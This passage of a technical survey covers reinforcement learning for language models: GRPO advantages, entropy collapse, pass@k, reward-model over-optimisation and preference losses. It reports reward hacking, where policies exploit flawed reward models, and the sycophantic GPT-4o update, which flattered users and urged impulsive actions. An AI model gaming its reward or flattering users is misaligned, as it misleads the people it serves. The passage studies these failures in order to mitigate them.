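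$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_K)}.$$

With eight answers that score 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the advantages are:

| Right answers out of 8 | GRPO: right | GRPO: wrong | Undivided: right | Undivided: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |

Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the update for prompts that the policy nearly always gets wrong or nearly always gets right. This doesn't help when all eight answers score the same, because every advantage is zero. Cui and colleagues leave out such prompts. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no right answer. With 32 answers per group, the share is still 72%.

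The division also magnifies tiny differences. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of 0.01 for correct formatting, all eight answers are wrong, and one has the right format. That answer receives an advantage of 2.65, the same as the only right answer in a group of eight would receive. Small random differences between reward model scores would be magnified in the same way.

Switching from scores to comparisons changes less for language models than for routing. If $k$ of $K$ answers are right, each right answer beats $K-k$ others and each wrong one loses to $k$. Dividing wins minus losses by $K$ gives $1-k/K$ for a right answer and $-k/K$ for a wrong one, which are the advantages without division by the standard deviation. With the exponential preference function, training on comparisons of right and wrong answers is therefore the same as REINFORCE with the average score as baseline. There is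 still no training signal when all the answers are right or all are wrong.

### Entropy and the performance ceiling

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. On average, 76% of the improvement and 73% of the loss of entropy occurred in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. The last two thirds of training added less than 7% of the total gain. They fitted accuracy $R$ to the policy's average entropy per token, $H$, with

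$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

A token is a word or part of a word, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each combination of model and data. With $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.6$, accuracy is 27% at an entropy of 0.5 and 38% at 0.1, and it reaches its maximum of 40% at zero entropy. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. GRPO, RLOO and a third algorithm all followed the same curve.

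A good fit doesn't establish that lost entropy causes the stall, because entropy would also fall in a policy that was getting better at choosing right answers. Direct attempts to preserve entropy gave mixed results. An entropy bonus had little effect or made entropy explode, except at one intermediate strength, which stabilised entropy but gave no better accuracy than the other settings. A KL penalty stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy.

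Cui and colleagues then looked at which updates reduce entropy. For a tabular softmax policy and a small step size $\eta$, the change is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tau \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(\tau),\; \pi(\tau)A(\tau)\big).$$

When there are two possible answers, reinforcing the right one narrows the policy if its probability is already 90%, but at first spreads the policy out if its probability is only 10%. In the reported runs, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and a few tokens dominated it. The top 0.02% averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

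Their remedies act only on those tokens. Clip-Cov leaves a small random selection of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose in both models tested:

| Model | GRPO | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 38.6% | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 45.8% | 50.3% | 52.2% |

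The same network could therefore do better on the same data than it had with ordinary GRPO, so the ceiling in the fitted curve was not a limit of the network. The published table does not include the spread between training runs, which matters more for the 7-billion-parameter model because its gains are small. Cui and colleagues also caution that others have seen different entropy patterns with different models or with data that the policy did not generate.

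Later work supports monitoring entropy as a symptom, but not treating it as a target. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that models that lost more entropy were also worse calibrated, meaning their confidence matched their accuracy less well. In *What Broke & Why*, a run without Clip-Cov kept its entropy, but its accuracy fluctuated. A run with Clip-Cov improved early, but its responses then became much shorter.

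### New solutions or familiar ones

A rise in accuracy could mean that the model has found solutions it couldn't write before, or that it now writes familiar ones more often. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%.

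If training raises one problem's success rate from 50% to 95% and lowers another's from 1% to 0.01%, average pass@1 rises from 25.5% to 47.5%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more problems, given 128 attempts at each, before reinforcement learning than after it.

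Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The starting model had at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The trained model's lower entropy doesn't fully explain the result either. When they raised its sampling temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. They concluded that the starting model sets an upper bound on what this kind of training can achieve.

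Some later results support the view that training concentrates a model's outputs on solutions it could already produce. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems for which a model's most probable answer was wrong before training but which it solved afterwards. The starting model solved all 29 within 64 samples. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the distribution of final outputs without reshaping the model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

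The same concentration can harm performance on problems that the starting model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) identifies these problems as fragile because a finite sample often misses their correct solutions. Its remedy keeps the policy close to the starting model on these prompts and trains normally on the rest.

Two papers give evidence against the claim of an upper bound. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through ordinary training. The model learned to solve some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts, including new problems as well as ones of the training type. It also stopped solving others, so the total can fall even when the model has made real gains. *h1* (2025) trained a model on increasingly long chains of GSM8K problems. On chains longer than any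 in training, the trained model did better than the starting one even at 128 attempts, though the paper calls this setting relatively artificial.

The method in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in three model families. It gives the policy guidance from a teacher on problems near or beyond the limit of what it can solve, then continues with reinforcement learning. The gain shows that a policy can exceed its starting ability, but not that it found the new solutions without the teacher's help.

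Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, and that these combine into solutions it couldn't previously produce. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right half the time solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds about 12% of the time. The starting model could already do each step some of the time, but it would almost certainly have failed all of 256 attempts at the whole problem. A softmax policy gives every text some probability, so a "new" solution can only mean one too rare to appear within a stated number of samples.

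On balance, the 2026 results support the concentrating view as a description of ordinary training, but not as a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly argues that training sharpens what the model already does well and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

### Rewarding the best of several samples

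If a user will sample many answers and can check them, training could maximise pass@k directly instead of average accuracy. The gradient for one problem is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[1-(1-p)^k\big] = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

The extra factor falls steeply as the policy improves. The table shows the gradient of the right answer's logit in a tabular policy with one right answer. The GRPO column assumes a very large group.

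| Success rate | Average accuracy | GRPO | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.008 |
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.016 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.30 | almost 0 |

The best-of-8 objective gives very little weight to problems that the policy solves half the time, so it does little to narrow the policy's answers to them. GRPO still trains the policy on problems it solves 50% or 90% of the time. The best-of-8 objective resembles the risk-seeking gradient for symbolic regression, and both are unsuitable for a user who wants one reliable answer.

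For $k = 256$, the extra factor is about 250 at a success rate of 0.01% and less than a trillionth at 12.5% (one right answer in eight). *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR* concludes that at such large $k$, only problems with no right answers in eight samples still matter for pass@k. In its experiments, restricting updates to those problems raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks. This is the most direct evidence that the choice of problems, rather than reinforcement learning itself, causes much of the lost coverage. The policy must still find a right answer eventually, because when the success rate $p$ is tiny, so is its gradient.

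### What a flat accuracy curve can mean

Accuracy may level off because of a plateau, lost diversity or a limit of the starting model, and each calls for a different test.

| Explanation | State of the policy | Test | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Improvement is possible, but the gradient is tiny | Train for longer, or supply good answers | Each has restored progress in some experiments |
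| Lost diversity | It no longer writes right answers that the starting model wrote | Give the starting model many attempts at problems the trained one fails | The starting model solves some of them |
| Limit of the starting model | Right answers were too rare to sample from the outset | Give the starting model many attempts, then follow those problems through training | Training later solves some of the failures |

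*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* restarted a run from an apparent plateau and trained it for 2,000 more steps at a constant learning rate. Accuracy, ignoring formatting errors, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, so the run had not reached a local optimum. An earlier change in the learning rate might have contributed to the plateau.

The explanations can also apply in sequence. If a policy loses a rare solution to a problem, its samples for that problem then all score zero, which leaves it on a plateau there. None of these studies establishes that a policy reached a local optimum.

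### Comparisons with other training methods

Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. The gap between the trained model's pass@1 and the starting model's pass@256 ranged only from 42.6 to 43.9 percentage points, so the pattern isn't specific to one algorithm. But all six are policy gradient methods that learn from their own samples, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two properties. A model trained to imitate its own correct answers would have nothing to imitate on a problem where every sample failed.

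Training methods that use another source of answers behave differently. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model imitates solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k well above the starting model's at every $k$. *ENVS* (2026) compared agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 54 test screens, the agent trained by policy gradient chose from a narrower range of actions than the starting model, while an agent trained to match a target distribution of actions chose from a wider range.

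*ENVS* also claims that policy gradient training on a policy's own samples can't increase entropy without an explicit bonus. Cui and colleagues' formula contradicts this, since reinforcing a rare right answer increases entropy. Entropy often falls in these experiments because most of the reinforced answers were already probable. The vanishing gradient in Razin and colleagues' theorem is more general, and applies to any policy that builds its output through softmax choices and follows the gradient of average reward, even with unlimited samples. In theory, the natural policy gradient would avoid the flat region, but for a model with a billion parameters it would require inverting a billion-by-billion matrix.

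## Over-optimisation of learned reward models, with and without policy gradients

Measuring over-optimisation requires a second source of quality judgements that is more accurate than the reward model. People could provide these, but tracking quality through a whole training run would be expensive because it would take a great many judgements.

### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost of human labellers by simulating them with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They treated its score as true quality and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, and optimised against each proxy while tracking both the proxy score and the gold score. Earlier researchers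 had often noticed over-optimisation, but this was the first careful measurement of it.

They optimised each proxy in two ways: with PPO, a policy gradient method, and with best-of-n, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers from the unchanged starting policy. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-n kept these answers:

| Answers drawn | Answer kept | Proxy score | Gold score |
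|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls, because a larger sample cannot lower the maximum. The gold score varies erratically on a single question, and its rise and fall become clear only in averages over many questions. In the last row, the gold model scores the pothole above the sponge, which shows that this stand-in for human judgement also makes mistakes. The gold and proxy models are the same kind of network, so their mistakes may be more alike than a proxy's and a person's would be, in which case the experiment understates over-optimisation.

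### The two curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the answers by $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and fitted these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

For both methods, $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it, with separate values for each method. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ when $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, where the slope $\alpha - 2\beta d$ is zero. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4.

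The divergence for best-of-n follows from the sample size alone, as long as no two answers tie:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

With these values, drawing 60,000 answers per question gives a worse result than drawing ten. All the gain disappears at a divergence of 16, which would take about 24 million answers.

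Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000. The PPO formula is less reliable because its slope is infinite at the start, where it probably fails. It peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines more gently than the best-of-n formula. A PPO curve returns to the starting quality at 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for a best-of-n curve.

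### Best-of-n as a control

Best-of-n computes no gradient and does not change the policy's parameters, so it has no learning rate or baseline to set badly and no early mistakes that feed into later updates. True quality still peaks and then falls as n grows. Over-optimisation therefore comes from selecting hard on a flawed score, and policy gradient training is only one way to do that. The genetic algorithm that seemed to exploit docking scores in drug design also suggests this, and methods such as DPO can over-optimise too.

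Reinforcement learning can move a model much further from its starting policy than best-of-n sampling can in practice. Sampling ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats to the KL divergence of best-of-n. Under PPO without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached a divergence of around 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 samples per question to reach the same divergence.

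PPO also needs more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain or the same degree of over-optimisation. KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing methods because it counts every change to the policy, including changes in wording that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they plotted gold score against proxy score. PPO began with a larger gap between the scores but peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

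So policy gradients make over-optimisation easier, though they don't cause it. With best-of-n, the extra answers have to be generated each time a user asks a question, which usually becomes too expensive before over-optimisation does much harm. A policy gradient run can pass the peak in true reward simply because nobody stopped it.

### Reward model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies led to less over-optimisation. With PPO, $\alpha$ hardly changed as the proxy grew, but $\beta$ fell smoothly, so the peak was higher and came later. More data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but training on 8,000 different comparisons did.

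Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. This surprised them, because a better optimiser of the same reward model would seem likely to exploit it sooner.

Rafailov and colleagues justify the KL penalty by the reward model's inaccuracy far from its training data. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without measurably raising the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like that of stopping early, because the policy settled at a point that an unpenalised run would have passed through. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, the penalty can keep a policy from training past its peak gold score but can't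 make that score higher.

### Rare comparisons and extreme estimates

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep favouring longer answers well past the point where extra length helps. Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Answers selected for a proxy score 2 points above average are then 1 point better on average. Half the apparent gain is noise, but selecting for a higher proxy score never lowers average quality.

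*Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model, even under a KL penalty. The penalty fails because a small increase in KL divergence can bring a large increase in reward. For example, if a worthless answer has a starting probability of one in a million and a mistaken score of 1,000, raising its probability to 1% adds about 10 to the average reward and only 0.08 to the KL divergence.

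Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe how such errors can arise. In their example, three outputs have true scores of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry function, the third output has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, nothing else in the data contradicts the result, so the best-fitting model places the third output infinitely far above the first. A policy that maximises the fitted score then produces the third output, whose true score is 0. Best-of-n would also choose that output whenever it appeared in the sample.

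This is the same unbounded estimate that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found in DPO, but here it occurs in the reward model. Stopping training early limits it. After one gradient step from equal scores, each output's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. That difference is about +461 for the first output and +1 for the third, so the lucky win does no harm yet. Zhu and colleagues use this to explain why developers usually train reward models for only an epoch or two.

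Their remedy softens the labels during training. After each pass, it replaces a label $y$ (initially 1 if the first output won) with a mixture of that label and the model's own prediction:

$$y \leftarrow (1-\lambda)\,y + \lambda\,\sigma(\hat r_1 - \hat r_2).$$

The scores for a common pair reach sensible values before its labels have moved much, whereas the label for a rare pair moves towards one half first, which keeps its scores close together. The only fixed point of the process has every label at one half and all scores equal, so training must still stop early.

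Zhu and colleagues tested this on a language model with 125 million parameters, using the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality. With ordinary reward models, true quality began to fall within a few thousand steps, whereas with softened labels it was still rising when the runs ended. They acknowledge that bias in the reward model, as well as this kind of random error, may contribute to over-optimisation.

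In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the labels always matched the gold scores, so no output could win a comparison by luck, but over-optimisation still appeared. This suggests that unlucky labels aren't necessary for over-optimisation, though they can make it worse. In both accounts, the reward model is least reliable where it has few comparisons, and maximisation favours the outputs whose reward it most overestimates.

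### Several reward models at once

If extreme scores are often accidents of one training run, separately trained models should disagree about them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. One was the mean, another was the lowest of the five, and the third was the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Two invented answers show the difference, with a multiple of 0.5:

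| | Scores from five models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 2.5, 2.4, 2.6, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 2.0, 1.9, 2.1, 2.0, 7.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

The mean still favours the second answer, and the two cautious scores favour the first.

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design with open models, and in some runs they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% when labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy. Neither cautious score led to over-optimisation with samples of up to 12,500 answers, but the ensemble's mean score did when labels were noisy.

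Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The cautious scores reduced it, but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, and the final policy was noticeably worse. This fits Gao and colleagues' view of the penalty as early stopping, since a strong penalty can keep the policy from reaching the best point.

The difference between the two methods may be due to how far each one searched. The best-of-n runs ended at a divergence of 8.4, whereas many PPO runs went far beyond that, although divergences aren't strictly comparable between the two methods. Five models trained on the same data are also likely to share some mistakes. If all five score long answers too highly, their scores will agree, and neither the lowest score nor the variance will reveal the error.

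### Retraining the reward model

New comparisons can correct shared mistakes. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of training with a gold model as judge. In each round they sampled answers from the latest policy, labelled them, trained a new reward model and ran 6,000 steps of PPO. They ran most settings with eight random seeds.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200, and fell below that of the starting policy. (By the formula above, best-of-n would need about $10^{87}$ samples to reach that divergence.) When each new round restarted from the original policy, the fourth-round gold scores stayed positive even at high divergences. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Pooling also gave it more data, but training it only on the newest comparisons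 prevented the collapse too, so the benefit of fresh data does not come only from having more of it.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted diminishing returns. If a policy covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, their PPO formula gives an extra gold score of $\beta d \log k$. The second round adds $0.69\,\beta d$, the third $0.41\,\beta d$ and the fourth $0.29\,\beta d$. The results match this prediction only loosely, because Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from the last policy, and Wolf and colleagues got their best results by starting afresh.

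Continuing from the previous round's policy did much worse. After over-optimising in the early rounds, that policy's average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth, despite newer reward models. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to falling entropy, because after so much training the policy's answers varied too little for it to learn from them. Over-optimisation can therefore lead the policy to a narrow set of bad answers, on which it then converges prematurely even after the reward model has improved.

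Collecting new judgements for every round is expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes R2M, a method meant to keep the reward model up to date without them. R2M feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model, so that the reward model has information about how the policy is changing. After each policy update, it retrains a small part of the reward model on pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group. The table shows results for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained with RLOO. The length-adjusted win rate comes from AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of a reference model.

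| Training | Win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 1,899 |
| Fixed reward model | 28.4% | 2,186 |
| Retraining only the reward model's final layer | 31.0% | 2,150 |
| R2M | 34.5% | 2,011 |

The policy trained with R2M moved further from its starting point than the one trained with a fixed reward model, yet its answers were better and shorter. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback comparisons also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%. These results are encouraging, but comparing finished policies doesn't show where quality would peak under longer training. R2M also retrains the reward model on labels from its own ranking. If the model ranks answers with a bad habit first, such as needless apology, retraining could entrench the habit, whereas fresh judgements could correct it.

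### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI, as quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, said that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, several training changes combined to cause the problem, and the chatbot's memory feature made it worse. OpenAI's usual evaluations and small user tests found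 nothing wrong. Some expert testers had raised concerns about the model's style, but OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy.

This looks like over-optimisation, because the measured results were good and the behaviour was bad. But OpenAI changed several things at once, and its account includes no curve of true quality against training, so outsiders can't tell whether quality rose and then fell. Adding the ratings may have made the reward wrong from the start, in which case even light training would have done harm. Or the ratings may have accurately recorded what users liked at the time, and the mistake was to treat approval as a measure of help. The gold-model design excludes that possibility by definition. We also can't tell whether the policy gradient contributed anything without a second run that applied best-of-n to the same reward, because selecting the most flattering of many answers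 could have produced the same behaviour.

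## Bounded and unbounded preference functions with learned rewards

Training on comparisons magnifies small score differences, whether they are real or mistaken. Unlike tour lengths, which always rank solutions correctly, a reward model sometimes ranks outputs in the wrong order. The shape of the training signal may therefore matter because a strong push on near-ties or extreme scores helps while the order is right and does harm once it is wrong. A reward model offers a way to test this, because it usually ranks the starting policy's outputs fairly well and gets worse as the policy moves away from them.

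### Three losses for direct training

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compared the logistic loss of DPO, the squared loss of IPO and the hinge loss of SLiC in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the trained models' summaries to those in the dataset.

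All three losses led to over-optimisation. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. When $\beta$ was low, most runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The policy had not yet trained on any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline.

IPO over-optimised least, while DPO and SLiC behaved similarly. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately with every loss, but the largest showed little or no over-optimisation with IPO. IPO also stayed closer to the starting policy at a given $\beta$, partly because the losses are scaled differently. Near the start, IPO's squared loss restrains the policy twice as strongly as DPO's logistic loss at the same $\beta$.

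The SLiC result does not fit the explanation well. SLiC's updates on a pair stop once the policy favours the winner by a set margin, whereas DPO's never stop entirely. If endless updates on learned pairs caused the decline, SLiC should have declined less than DPO. One possible reason it didn't is that updates from other pairs can carry a learned pair past the margin. The squared loss corrects this overshoot, but the hinge loss does not.

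None of the losses directly controls the probability of outputs missing from the data. Suppose one judge prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody has compared C with anything. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that gives almost all of it to C and splits the rest equally between A and B. In a small simulated task with one comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses could move substantial probability to sequences outside the data, although the results varied between runs.

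They also measured how often each policy's implied scores put held-out pairs in the right order. Among models of the same size, this accuracy had no discernible relationship with the win rate. The explanation therefore works only if "the right order" means the right order of the outputs that the policy currently produces, which may differ greatly from those in the dataset.

### Changing the implied score

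Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, kept DPO's logistic loss but changed the link between the policy's probabilities and its implied score. For an output whose probability is $z$ times its starting value, the two links are

$$\text{DPO: } \beta \log z, \qquad\qquad \chi\text{PO: } \beta\,(z + \log z).$$

χPO stands for chi-squared preference optimisation. Suppose the data imply that one output deserves a score $10\beta$ higher than another whose probability has not changed. DPO must make the first output 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start, whereas χPO must make it only 8.8 times as probable. When an output becomes much rarer, the logarithm dominates and the two links behave alike.

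The new link corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{\tau} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} - 1\right)^2.$$

Raising an answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds only 0.08 to the KL divergence but about 50 to the chi-squared divergence.

Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee against over-optimisation. With high probability, and with $\beta$ chosen for the comparison policy $\pi^*$, the true score of the trained policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

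$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C^{\pi^*} = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)}\right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $R$ is the range of true scores, $V$ limits the differences between implied scores, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry function, that the pairs come from the starting policy, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.

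The coverage term $C^{\pi^*}$ measures how well the data represent the comparison policy. If that policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gives half the time, $C^{\pi^*}$ is 2. If the starting policy gives the answer one time in a million, $C^{\pi^*}$ is a million, and the same guarantee needs 500,000 times as many comparisons. χPO is therefore guaranteed to do nearly as well as any well-covered policy, but not to find a better answer that the starting policy rarely gives. Earlier guarantees for DPO require the data to cover every policy that training might choose, including bad ones. The factor $e^{2R}$ is about 22,000 when scores span five points, so the bound can't be used to estimate how much data a real model needs.

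An example from the paper shows how the link limits the damage from a wrong score. The starting policy gives answer A half the time and answers B and C 0.5% each. The rest goes to a worthless answer, D. A's true score is 0.5, B's is 1, and C's is 0. With 100 comparisons, there is a 13% chance that neither B nor C appears in the data. Training then can't tell which of the two is good, and it may wrongly give C a score of 1 and B a score of 0. At $\beta = 0.1$, the same mistaken scores produce very different policies:

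| | Starting policy | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Probability of C | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |
| Average true score | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

DPO ends up worse than the policy it started from. Doubling its $\beta$ would raise the average to 0.42, so careful tuning can recover most of the loss in this example. Huang and colleagues also constructed a harder example in which DPO fails for every value of $\beta$.

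They then trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, with three random seeds per setting and GPT-4o as judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

After one pass at the usual $\beta$ of 0.05, the difference is well within the variation between seeds. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates longer training and a badly chosen $\beta$. It can still over-optimise. At the higher $\beta$, its win rate fell by 8.5 percentage points between one and four passes, while at the lower $\beta$ it stayed between 50% and 53%. Under the explanation, we would expect the opposite, because a lower $\beta$ weakens the penalty and should let mistaken scores do more harm.

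### Log-sigmoid rewards

When training uses a separate reward model, developers can reshape its scores before the policy gradient uses them. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, replaced each score $r$ with

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reply that is good enough for that prompt. For helpfulness, they estimated the score that 85% of the starting policy's replies fall below. For harmlessness, they used the score of a refusal such as "I can't answer that".

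The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. A plain sigmoid lies between 0 and 1. The table gives the approximate gain in training reward for each extra point of raw score.

| Raw score minus reference | Raw reward | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

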